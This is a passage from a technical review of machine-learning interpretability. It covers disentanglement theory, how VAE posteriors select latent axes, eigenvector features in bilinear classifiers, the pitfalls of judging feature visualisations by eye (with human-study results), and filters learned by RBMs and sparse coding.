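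Recent work looks for conditions that restore identifiability to nonlinear generators. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require different variables to change the image in perpendicular directions. If $f$ is now the generator, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

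at every point. They add a technical condition that excludes effects which appear only when several variables change together. With smooth, invertible generators and independent variables, at most one of them Gaussian, they prove that the latent variables are identifiable. They extend the result to dependent variables if every combination of values can occur. One of their examples is the position of a ball on a field. Distances along the two sides of the field satisfy this requirement, while for a distance and an angle from the centre, the possible distances depend on the angle.

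Perpendicular effects are not enough, as the strokes example shows. Raising the sum and raising the difference also change the image in perpendicular directions, so the mixed code passes that test, but it fails the other one because only four of the nine combinations of its values occur in the data.

Simon and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the impossibility theorem, although they present it as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It relies on the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues say a method must make. It also gives little direct support to the generative hypothesis, because training a generator to match the data distribution does not make its variables act in perpendicular directions. Simon and colleagues added that requirement as a penalty when they trained *normalizing flows*, generators built from invertible steps so that they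 can compute exact probabilities, and they report that these reliably recovered the true factors. The factors people name may not have perpendicular effects, since turning a head and lengthening the hair, for example, change many of the same pixels.

### How a VAE chooses its axes

A VAE's Gaussian prior should leave its latent variables free to rotate, yet the variables often match recognisable properties. Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to the form of the encoder. In a standard VAE, each latent variable has its own standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and the noise is independent across variables, so the covariance matrix of the code has zeros off its diagonal. Researchers call this a *diagonal posterior*.

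Let $c_j$ be the change in the decoded image per unit change in variable $j$. For small noise, the extra reconstruction error that the noise causes is approximately

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \|c_j\|^2$$

The network could reduce this error by shrinking every $\sigma_j$, but the KL penalty makes that costly. When the noise in the informative variables is small, the penalty depends on it almost entirely through $-\sum_j \log \sigma_j^2$. For a given penalty, the product of the $\sigma_j$ is therefore constant, and the network can make one variable more precise only by making another less so. The best division gives every variable the same contribution $\sigma_j^2\|c_j\|^2$. With $d$ variables, the remaining error is

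$$d \left(\prod_j \sigma_j^2\, \|c_j\|^2\right)^{1/d}$$

Since the product of the $\sigma_j$ is constant, only the product of the lengths $\|c_j\|$ can change. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume of the box whose edges are the vectors $c_j$. The product of the edge lengths is never smaller than this volume, and equals it only when the edges are perpendicular. The VAE therefore does best when its latent variables change the image in perpendicular directions.

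In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, a linear decoder maps two latent variables to three outputs, and the squared lengths of its columns are 50 and 3. If the product of the two noise standard deviations is 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50 \times 3} \approx 24.5$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5, which still sum to 53, but the smallest error rises to about 52.4. The original axes do better because one variable has most of the effect on the output, and encoding that variable more precisely keeps the error low. The columns are not quite perpendicular, so the best rotation would lower the error a little further, to about 23.2.

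For a linear decoder, this mechanism leads to the axes of principal component analysis. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, shows how the symmetry breaks. The decoder weights that maximise the likelihood have the form

$$W = A(\Lambda - s^2 I)^{1/2} R$$

The columns of $A$ are the leading principal components, $\Lambda$ holds their variances, $s^2$ is the variance of the pixel noise and $R$ is any rotation. Every $R$ fits the data equally well. The covariance of the code given an image is $s^2 R^\top \Lambda^{-1} R$, and if the variances differ, this matrix is diagonal only when $R$ just reorders the variables and flips their signs. An encoder limited to diagonal covariances can match the true posterior only for these rotations, so training settles on one of them.

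With a nonlinear decoder, the argument applies only near each code. Allen derives an exact relation between the encoder's covariance and the decoder's derivatives, but this relation constrains the derivatives only on average over the noise. It therefore encourages perpendicular effects but doesn't guarantee them.

The mechanism cannot separate two directions that have equal effects. Two strokes of the same size and darkness give the same product of lengths in the separate and mixed codes, so the diagonal posterior does not favour either code. If the first stroke covered four times as many pixels, the product of the squared lengths would be 4 for the separate strokes and 6.25 for the mixture. The VAE would then separate the strokes because they differ in size, whether or not a person would regard them as separate things.

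Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much VAEs depend on such differences. They used two sets of synthetic images, dSprites (simple white shapes at various positions, sizes and angles) and Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room). In both sets, changing one of the known factors happens to move an image along its local principal directions. The researchers altered each image slightly to change those directions while leaving the factors intact. The disentanglement scores of the leading VAE methods fell drastically, while permutation contrastive learning, which is not a VAE method, did as well as before. Permutation contrastive learning relies on the order of images in time, so its success does not show that still images alone contain enough information. But the failure of the VAEs suggests that their readable variables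 on these benchmarks came from a match between the data and the diagonal posterior.

### A generative objective or a convenient approximation

It is debatable whether this mechanism supports the generative hypothesis. Rolínek and colleagues call the effect an accident in their paper's title because they assume researchers chose the diagonal form to simplify the calculations. In the linear case, every rotation of the latent space matches the data distribution equally well, so the diagonal approximation alone selects the axes. But the generative objective arguably contributes, because the noise and the KL penalty both come from the VAE's derivation as a generative model, and a plain autoencoder has neither.

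Rolínek and colleagues compared four networks that help separate these influences: a plain autoencoder, a standard VAE, a *β-VAE*, and a β-VAE whose encoder could output any covariance matrix. A β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a factor $\beta$, usually greater than 1. Allowing any covariance matrix restores the rotational symmetry. They scored each code from 0 to 1, where a high score means that one latent variable is much more informative about each known factor than any other. They used dSprites and two synthetic data sets made by embedding the points of a square in a higher-dimensional space, one linearly and one nonlinearly.

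| Network | dSprites | Linear embedding | Nonlinear embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| β-VAE, any covariance | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.31 | 0.42 ± 0.24 |
| VAE, diagonal | 0.21 ± 0.10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| β-VAE, diagonal | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.16 |

The β-VAE with an unrestricted covariance still has noise, a KL penalty and a prior to generate from, but it did not score clearly better than the autoencoder. Restricting its noise to the diagonal form raised the score on all three data sets. This is among the closest evidence to a matched comparison, and it supports the rival view. However, the scores varied widely between runs, especially on the nonlinear data. They also measure agreement with factors that the makers of the data chose, and nobody asked people to interpret the variables.

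Rolínek and colleagues also measured how far each decoder's latent variables were from having perpendicular effects on its output, where 0 is a perfect score. The standard VAE's advantage over the autoencoder was smaller on MNIST than on dSprites. On dSprites, the VAE scored 1.08 and the autoencoder 1.62. On MNIST, the VAE scored 1.59, the autoencoder 1.83 and a decoder with random weights 2.11, so even the VAE was far from 0.

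Limited capacity is another constraint that might make features interpretable. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) argues that a larger $\beta$ restricts how much information the code can carry and so encourages the network to separate the factors. If capacity is limited, the network should first encode the factor that most reduces its reconstruction error. The difference between the two diagonal networks on dSprites, 0.21 against 0.33, fits this account. But the β-VAE with any covariance is also penalized for the information in its code, and its low score suggests that limited capacity alone does not align the factors with individual variables.

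A useful missing comparison is an autoencoder with independent noise in each code variable, a fixed total precision and a limit on the scale of its code, but no prior to match. The derivation above would apply to it unchanged. If its variables were as readable as those of a β-VAE, the ability to generate would have added nothing to readability beyond the effect of the noise.

GANs have no diagonal posterior, but Allen notes that researchers have trained them to disentangle by adding a penalty that makes the effects of their variables perpendicular or stops the variables from interacting.

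### Readable features in classifiers

If other constraints can produce readable features, such features should also appear in networks that neither generate nor reconstruct. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found them in small classifiers trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothes. Their networks had a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear output for each class. A *bilinear layer* applies two weight matrices to its input and multiplies the results element by element:

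$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Each output of the network is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. For a given class, a symmetric matrix $Q$ can hold all these weights, and its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the output exactly:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i^\top x)^2$$

When an image resembles an eigenvector, that eigenvector adds to the class score if its eigenvalue is positive and subtracts from it if its eigenvalue is negative. The researchers could project the eigenvectors back onto the pixels and view them as images without running any data through the network.

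For MNIST, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually showed a stroke specific to the digit or resembled the whole digit. The first two eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected its lower part. For clothes, the eigenvectors detected edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the network's accuracy. In networks of the same size trained from different starting weights, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

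These pictures depended on regularisation. Without it, the eigenvectors put large weights on rarely active pixels near the border. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed these artefacts, and more noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Shifting, rotating or blurring the images made the eigenvectors smoother but did not stop them overfitting to the border pixels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference even at rates above one half. Noise that turns single pixels black or white led to lower accuracy and less readable eigenvectors than Gaussian noise.

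*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), the earlier workshop version, reports that adding noise to the inputs of every layer raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well, which shrinks the weights during training, returned accuracy to its original level but made the features look even cleaner. The researchers suggest that many settings of the weights classify equally well and that regularisation favours the more interpretable ones. The argument for the generative hypothesis is the same, except that the requirement to produce realistic samples takes the place of noise and weight decay.

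The two papers disagree on some details. In the later one, weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues but hardly changed how the eigenvectors looked. Its main text also states that input noise leads to fewer important eigenvectors, but the measurements in its appendix show more of them, each using fewer pixels. The claim that noise changes these features is therefore well supported, but it is less clear that noise makes the whole network simpler.

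Two experiments tested the eigenvectors by more than their appearance. In the first, a network learned to detect images similar to either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue reproduced that picture, so the method recovered a known answer. In the second, Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors for the digit 3 to build patterns that they added to images of other digits. The network misclassified more of these images as 3s than when the pixels of the added pattern were scrambled. The patterns did not look like a 3, even when the eigenvector did.

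The classifiers show that readable features do not require a generative objective. Pearce and colleagues did not train autoencoders or generators of the same design, so their results do not show how classifiers compare with either. Labels may also explain part of the result, since a detector for the class "3" would be expected to resemble a 3, and a network trained without labels has no such target. The researchers themselves judged which eigenvectors were interpretable, and some eigenvectors have more than one meaning. For example, because the activation is a square, one eigenvector for the digit 1 responds to strokes at two different slants, one in its positive part and the other in its negative part.

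The benefit of denoising may come from the noise, whatever the network has to output. Denoising seemed promising because noise forces a network to respond sensibly to inputs away from the data, but a classifier trained on noisy images has to do the same without ever producing an image. This is still hard to reconcile with a simple version of the generative hypothesis.

### How far the theorem binds real networks

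The impossibility theorem concerns what the data can determine, but what a network learns also depends on its architecture and how it learns. Locatello and colleagues write that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. For example, a network of limited size might draw an image more easily from an object's position and size than from a complicated mixture of the two, which it would first have to undo.

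This reply is convincing for nonlinear mixtures, which take extra computation to undo. It is weaker for rotations of a Gaussian code, which the first layer can absorb without extra computation. Under ordinary gradient descent, a rotated solution is exactly as likely as the original if the first layer is fully connected and its initial weights come from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, break this symmetry, but there is no evident reason for them to favour axes that a person could name.

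Unlike latent variables, the units inside a network have preferred axes, which come from their activation functions. For example, a common activation function replaces negative values with zero, so it turns two units with values 1 and −1 into (1, 0). If we first take the scaled sum and difference of the values, then apply the function and convert back, the result is (1, −1). Rotating the units therefore changes what the network computes, and the next layer cannot in general undo the change. Because these units can't be rotated freely, as latent variables can, a generator could have readable units even if its latent variables were thoroughly mixed. However, an autoencoder with the same activation functions has the same preferred axes, so any advantage for the generator would have to come from how training on its objective shapes the network's use of them.

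## The case against judging features by eye

Both sides have relied heavily on pictures as evidence. Hinton recognised pen strokes in the filters of his RBM, and Pearce and colleagues did so in the eigenvectors of a classifier. On a third view, such pictures are weak evidence for either side. Whether a picture looks like something depends on what the network learned, but also on how the researchers drew it, which features they picked and what the training images contained. A recognisable picture may therefore be little help in working out what a feature does, or which training objective produces better features.

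Even a filter with two weights can mislead. Suppose that a stroke of intensity $s$ falls on one pixel, and that the lighting $n$, which varies between images, brightens that pixel and another in a distant corner equally:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

A unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$ measures the stroke exactly. The corner pixel, $x_2$, holds no information about the stroke and only cancels the lighting. But a picture of the unit's weights shows a bright spot where the stroke falls and a dark spot in the corner, so a viewer might conclude that the unit compares two parts of a drawing. To see what the corner does, the viewer would have to know how the pixels vary together in the data, which the picture does not show.

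### What the drawing method adds

Hinton could draw his filters directly because their weights connect to pixels. For deeper layers, researchers usually synthesise an image that activates a chosen feature strongly, which is called a *feature visualisation*, or one that reproduces a whole layer's response to a photograph, which is called an *inversion*. Many images may satisfy either requirement, and most of them look like noise. The usual remedy is to add a *naturalness prior*, a penalty on images that lack the simple statistical properties of photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, choose the inversion $x$ that minimises

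$$R(x) + C\,\frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the layer's response to $x$, and $\Phi_0$ is its response to the original photograph. $R$ penalises extreme pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a smaller $C$ gives this penalty more influence.

The researchers tested the effect of the prior on 13 people who did not know this line of research. They reconstructed images from the responses of AlexNet, an image classifier, to 25 photographs at four layers, using no prior, a weak one or a strong one. Each person saw two of these versions at a time and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. At every layer, people preferred images made with at least a weak prior over those made with none, and for the deepest layers they strongly preferred the strong prior. At those layers, the strong prior had little or no effect on how closely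 the image reproduced the network's response. The network's weights stayed the same throughout, so the pictures became easier to understand without any change in the features.

The penalty $R$ favours the more natural of many pictures that fit equally well, just as the generative objective is supposed to favour more natural solutions in the network. Anyone comparing pictures from two networks has to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the objective. Using the same settings for both networks may not be enough, because a setting that suits one can suit the other badly. Mahendran and Vedaldi used values of $C$ from 300 for early layers down to 1 for the deepest.

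They also drew the same object detectors with two methods, their own and an earlier one called HOGgle. The detectors were templates for objects such as bicycles and cars, based on a hand-designed description of the edges in an image. HOGgle drew stronger and straighter edges, for example along the roof of a car, while their own method showed finer detail, such as the wheels of a bicycle. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that HOGgle's edges may come from the dictionary of natural images it draws with. A viewer who saw only the HOGgle pictures might have thought the straight edges came from the detector.

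### Components drawn in pixel space

Researchers can inspect a generator without a separate drawing method, by changing one of its latent variables or units and looking at the image it produces. However, the rest of the generator acts as a naturalness prior, because training has made it turn its internal activations into something like a training image. In the two-stroke example, changing $c_1$ flipped both strokes, yet every resulting image was a real one. In Rolínek and colleagues' rotated code for faces, one variable turned the head, brightened the skin and lengthened the hair. Each image could still be a convincing face, and someone who saw only a few might label the variable "head angle". Realistic images show that the generator works well, but they don't show that the variable has a single meaning.

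First-layer filters can also resemble image parts for a reason that has little to do with their function. When gradient descent trains a fully connected first layer, each update to the weights of unit $j$ is proportional to

$$-\sum_n \delta_{nj}\, x_n$$

where $x_n$ is an input image and $\delta_{nj}$ measures how the loss on that image changes with the unit's total input. The objective affects the coefficients $\delta_{nj}$, but the update is always a weighted sum of input images. Without weight decay, the finished filter is therefore its random starting weights plus a weighted sum of such images. On handwritten digits, these sums can easily contain pieces of strokes. They need not do so, since a sum of thousands of images with positive and negative coefficients can take almost any form. Still, a filter that resembles a stroke is weaker evidence than it would be if the weights had no such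 connection to the images.

### Picking the examples

Most published pictures show a small fraction of a network's features. Suppose two networks have 500 units each, of which 50 are recognisable in one and 150 in the other. A figure with the best 20 from each would make them look equally good. If one research group shows its best units and another shows a random sample, the worse network may even look better.

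Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided picking filters that had an obvious meaning. In VGG-M, another image classifier, they found that some visualisations evoked objects or parts of objects but were hard to interpret clearly. They consider this unsurprising, because a network may spread a meaning over several units.

Selection can also happen before anyone chooses a feature, when researchers choose between training runs. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an autoencoder in which few features are active at once, and researchers usually train it on another network's activations to find readable directions in them. Some researchers developing SAEs for image models have chosen between runs by looking at samples of the features, because they lacked a good measure of readability. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it biases a comparison. If readability varies between runs by chance and is normally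 distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A group that picked the best of ten generators and trained only one autoencoder could therefore report a large difference in readability even if the two kinds of network were equally readable on average.

### Untrained networks as controls

If a picture shows what a network has learned, removing the learned weights should change it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's output. A saliency map explains the response to one image and a feature visualisation is meant to explain a unit in general, but researchers often judge both by eye. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working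 back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but could only guess on new images.

Maps made by *guided backpropagation*, which traces the output back towards the pixels and discards negative values on the way, did not change even when the whole network was random. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change with each pixel, did change. Some other methods multiply this gradient by the image. After several blocks of the network had become random, their maps still showed the outline of the bird in an example photograph, because the photograph had been multiplied into them. However, the signs of the values, which indicate whether each pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched the original map. An ordinary edge detector,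 which uses neither a network nor training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

The result of such a test depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows this with tasks in which an image contains two objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for a trained network differed from those for a random one. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be informative in other settings.

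Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on SAEs for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, using text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature.

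For the largest model the researchers tested, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. When the researchers gave the trained network a new random vector each time a word appeared, the descriptions worked only about as well as guessing. The descriptions of the random networks' features were therefore accurate, but the structure they described probably came from the text. Many features responded to a single word or a few words, and a random network can preserve the difference between words without having learned anything. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks stayed simple, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

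The result is limited evidence about images, because Heap and colleagues studied text, used a language model as the judge, and found that random weights did lower the scores in the smallest networks. But image data also have structure, which an untrained network could pass on to its features, so a comparison of two trained image networks needs the same random-weights control.

An untrained network is a weak control for pictures made by a generator, because it produces no recognisable images and any trained generator would look better. A random direction in the trained generator's latent space is a stricter control, because moving along it also produces realistic images. If viewers can name the resulting changes as easily as the changes made by the variables under study, those variables are no more interpretable than arbitrary mixtures of latent variables.

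### Visualisations that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations display almost anything. They altered a classifier so that every unit in its last layer had a misleading visualisation, and its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another classifier, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing its accuracy. Both changes are possible because synthesised images differ from photographs, so a network can respond differently to each.

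Few researchers would sabotage their own network, so it matters more whether visualisations mislead when nobody has interfered. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class. If the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled similarity so that 0 was the typical value for photographs of different classes and 1 was the value for photographs of the same class. The similarity between photographs and the visualisation for their class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The visualisation therefore activated the right final unit, but largely through different earlier units than the photographs did.

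They also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from the images that activate a unit most and least. Imagine two units with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, whose activations are

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x^{20}$$

Both units' activations are lowest at $x = 0$ and highest at $x = 1$, so their visualisations are identical. But at $x = 0.9$, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is about 0.12. Geirhos and colleagues show that, for neural networks in general, knowing the two extreme images and their activations does not guarantee a better prediction of a unit's activation on other inputs than always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest values. This also holds for functions that only ever rise with their inputs. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight-line function of one variable.

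The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and real units may be far from the worst case. It also does not apply to pictures of first-layer filters. A picture of a filter shows every weight, whereas a visualisation of a linear unit with many inputs shows only each weight's sign. Hinton's filter images are therefore more complete evidence about individual units than visualisations of deep units, although they do not show how later layers use the first-layer units.

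### Testing people on vision features

Asking people to predict a feature's activation on new images can test whether they understand it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran this test on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They chose 84 units at random from each network, drawing first a layer and then a unit within it. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

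When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time. Their accuracy varied little between the nine networks, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Synthesised visualisations helped less than photographs in every network for which the researchers made them. One ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, and its visualisations helped people much more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Training can therefore make visualisations of units more helpful without making the units clearly easier to understand.

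The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units. The two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the data set. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply, and it fell close to chance with synthesised examples. Units that people understood well in the easy test were not always easy to understand in the harder one. Labels based on the strongest examples may therefore describe only a small part of a unit's behaviour.

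Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with this test. They replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. People should then have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a *vision transformer*, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They could still use the weakly activating photographs to rule out the wrong answer. In the original study, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Those scores are 23 and about 26 points above the new baselines, which reverses the networks' order. Knowing what a unit does not respond to is part of understanding it, so it is debatable whether the whole baseline should count as an error. But this kind of test cannot separate that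 knowledge from an understanding of what does activate the unit.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants did not choose between two answers. They used SAEs to extract features from six vision transformers: ViT-S and ViT-B, trained with labels; CLIP and SigLIP, trained to match images with text; and DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on images alone. None had been trained to generate or reconstruct images. For each of 559 sampled photographs, the researchers selected the three features that mattered most to each network's classification. Participants saw a synthesised visualisation of a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active.

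In the *localizability* task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Let $p$ be the proportion of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the one at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same proportion for the average heatmap value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,(p - p_\mu)/(1 - p_\mu) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

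A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the average value. When a feature is active in only a small area, the average value can be higher than 70% of the pixels, and random clicks would then average 0.40. The scale is thus somewhat harsher on such features.

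In the *semanticity* task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A model that compares images with text measured how well each description fitted the photographs (*plausibility*, for which chance was 0.19). Another model measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature matched (*agreement*). The researchers recruited about 440 people for the two tasks and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives localizability as a percentage, for the original heatmaps and for a second set made by a different method.

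| Network | Localizability | Localizability, second heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

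People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least on what the features were. A viewer's sense of having understood a feature is therefore a poor substitute for a test. DINOv2's last place in localizability depends on which heatmaps are used. With the second set, SigLIP scores lowest, but DINOv2 still scores well below ViT-B.

ViT-B scored higher on localizability, plausibility and agreement than the four networks of similar size trained without class labels. The size of its lead is less certain, because its advantage over DINOv3 in localizability falls from 6.4 points to 1.4 with the second heatmaps. The networks also differed in their training data, and Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for sorting photographs into ImageNet's classes, which may favour networks trained with labels. The study is therefore not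 a matched comparison of training objectives, although its tasks could be used in one.

Across the six networks, accuracy at classifying images had no significant relation to any of the three measures of interpretability. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. Six networks are too few to separate this property from others that vary with it, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation of this kind among individual units. If concentration matters, a generative objective could affect readability just by making features more or less concentrated, so researchers would have to measure concentration separately.

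### The case for looking

These results show that pictures are weak proof, but researchers can still use them to form hypotheses quickly. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, an older classifier, would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. A researcher can look through thousands of pictures in a few days and decide which units to test this way. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend feature visualisation for exploration, though not for confirmation, and advise combining it with other methods, such as examining natural images that activate the unit.

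The early layers of one classifier had two groups of filters that worked independently of each other. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an image from each group alone, one reconstruction mainly showed colour and the other mainly showed sharp edges and brightness. This suggests that removing the colour from a photograph should change the first group's activity more than the second's, a prediction that can be tested without judging images by eye.

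Researchers can test predictions about a generator in a similar way, by switching off units and seeing what disappears from its images. Either kind of test can show that a prediction is wrong, whereas a viewer can nearly always find some description for a picture. Judging features by eye can also provide a measurement, if viewers see randomly chosen features without knowing which network they came from. That would show which network's features look more recognisable, the first of the three senses of "interpretable", but not whether the features do what they appear to do.

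A claim that one network's features are more readable than another's, based on pictures, should pass the following checks:

- The researchers drew both sets of features with the same method, set its naturalness prior by the same rule, and checked that the difference remains when the prior is weaker.
- They chose the features at random or by a rule fixed in advance, gave both networks the same number of training runs, and reported how many features nobody could interpret.
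- The features look more readable than those of a network with random weights or, for a generator, than random directions in its latent space.
- The viewers did not know which network a feature came from.
- People who saw the pictures could predict the feature's activity on new images, including ones that activate it only moderately, and did better than people who saw uninformative examples.
- Changing the feature inside the network had the effect that its label implies and left unrelated properties alone.

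## What learned filters look like under each objective

A first-layer filter is the simplest feature to inspect because an image of it shows every weight. Researchers have compared such images since the 1990s, mostly using handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. The most closely matched comparison shows that an autoencoder's shapeless filters can become edge and stroke detectors when its task changes from copying to denoising. Sparsity can produce similar filters without denoising, and pooling may too.

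### Filters from a generative model of digits

Hinton trained his RBM for 100 passes through 50,000 digit images of 28 × 28 pixels and published pictures of some of its filters. Most covered only a small part of the image. Some had a bright spot inside a dark surround, or the reverse, which he considers a good way to model how pixels near an active pixel tend to be active too. Others matched a piece of a stroke and had negative weights on the area further from the centre of the image.

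The filters that looked like fingerprints spread over much of the image, and their units were on about half the time. Hinton notes that forcing units to turn on only rarely eliminates these filters. Generative training did not exclude them and may have encouraged them, because a binary unit that is on half the time can carry one bit about each image, while a unit that is on 5% of the time can carry only about 0.29 bits. When the number of units is fixed, the more informative kind can help a network model the data, whether or not a person can interpret them.

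Hinton did not draw the filters of an autoencoder trained on the same digits, so we cannot tell from his pictures which shapes were due to the generative objective. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors*, Osendorfer, Bayer and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of sparsity within a generative model. They trained an RBM for real-valued pixels, with 512 units, on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, both with and without a sparsity penalty, and kept all other settings the same. The penalty encouraged each unit to be active for about 5% of patches.

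The researchers then used the units' activations to judge whether two patches showed the same spot in a scene. They set the threshold so that the system found 95% of the true matches, and measured how often it accepted a false match. After training on all three scenes, the sparse RBM had that error rate at 37.5% on the Statue of Liberty, compared with 48.7% for the ordinary RBM. The rates were 26.6% and 33.5% for Notre Dame, and 33.6% and 42.1% for Half Dome.

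The sparse RBM learned *Gabor-like* filters, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Osendorfer and colleagues do not show the ordinary RBM's filters, so they compare the two RBMs only on usefulness. They also tried sparse and denoising autoencoders and report that none did as well as the sparse RBM. That favours the generative model, but it is hard to weigh because they give no error rates for the autoencoders.

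### Edge detectors from reconstruction and sparsity

Ten years before Hinton's report, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, had obtained edge detectors by combining reconstruction with a sparsity penalty. They described an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$ and minimised

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma)$$

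The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that spread their activity over many coefficients $a_i$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the main experiment, $S(x) = \log(1 + x^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, the $S$ terms add up to 0.69 for coefficients of 1 and 0, and to 0.81 for two coefficients of 0.71, which have the same sum of squares. For each patch, the method first found the coefficients that minimised $E$. It then adjusted the patterns to reduce the remaining reconstruction error.

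Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. They first *whitened* the photographs, which evens out the variance across coarse and fine detail. Nearly all the patterns became localised edges or stripes at various positions, angles and scales, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the visual cortex.

For comparison, the researchers also calculated the principal components of photographic patches. These components spread over the whole patch, although a few had a visible orientation. Random noise with the same average amount of coarse and fine detail as the photographs produced the same components, so the orientation did not come from edges in the photographs.

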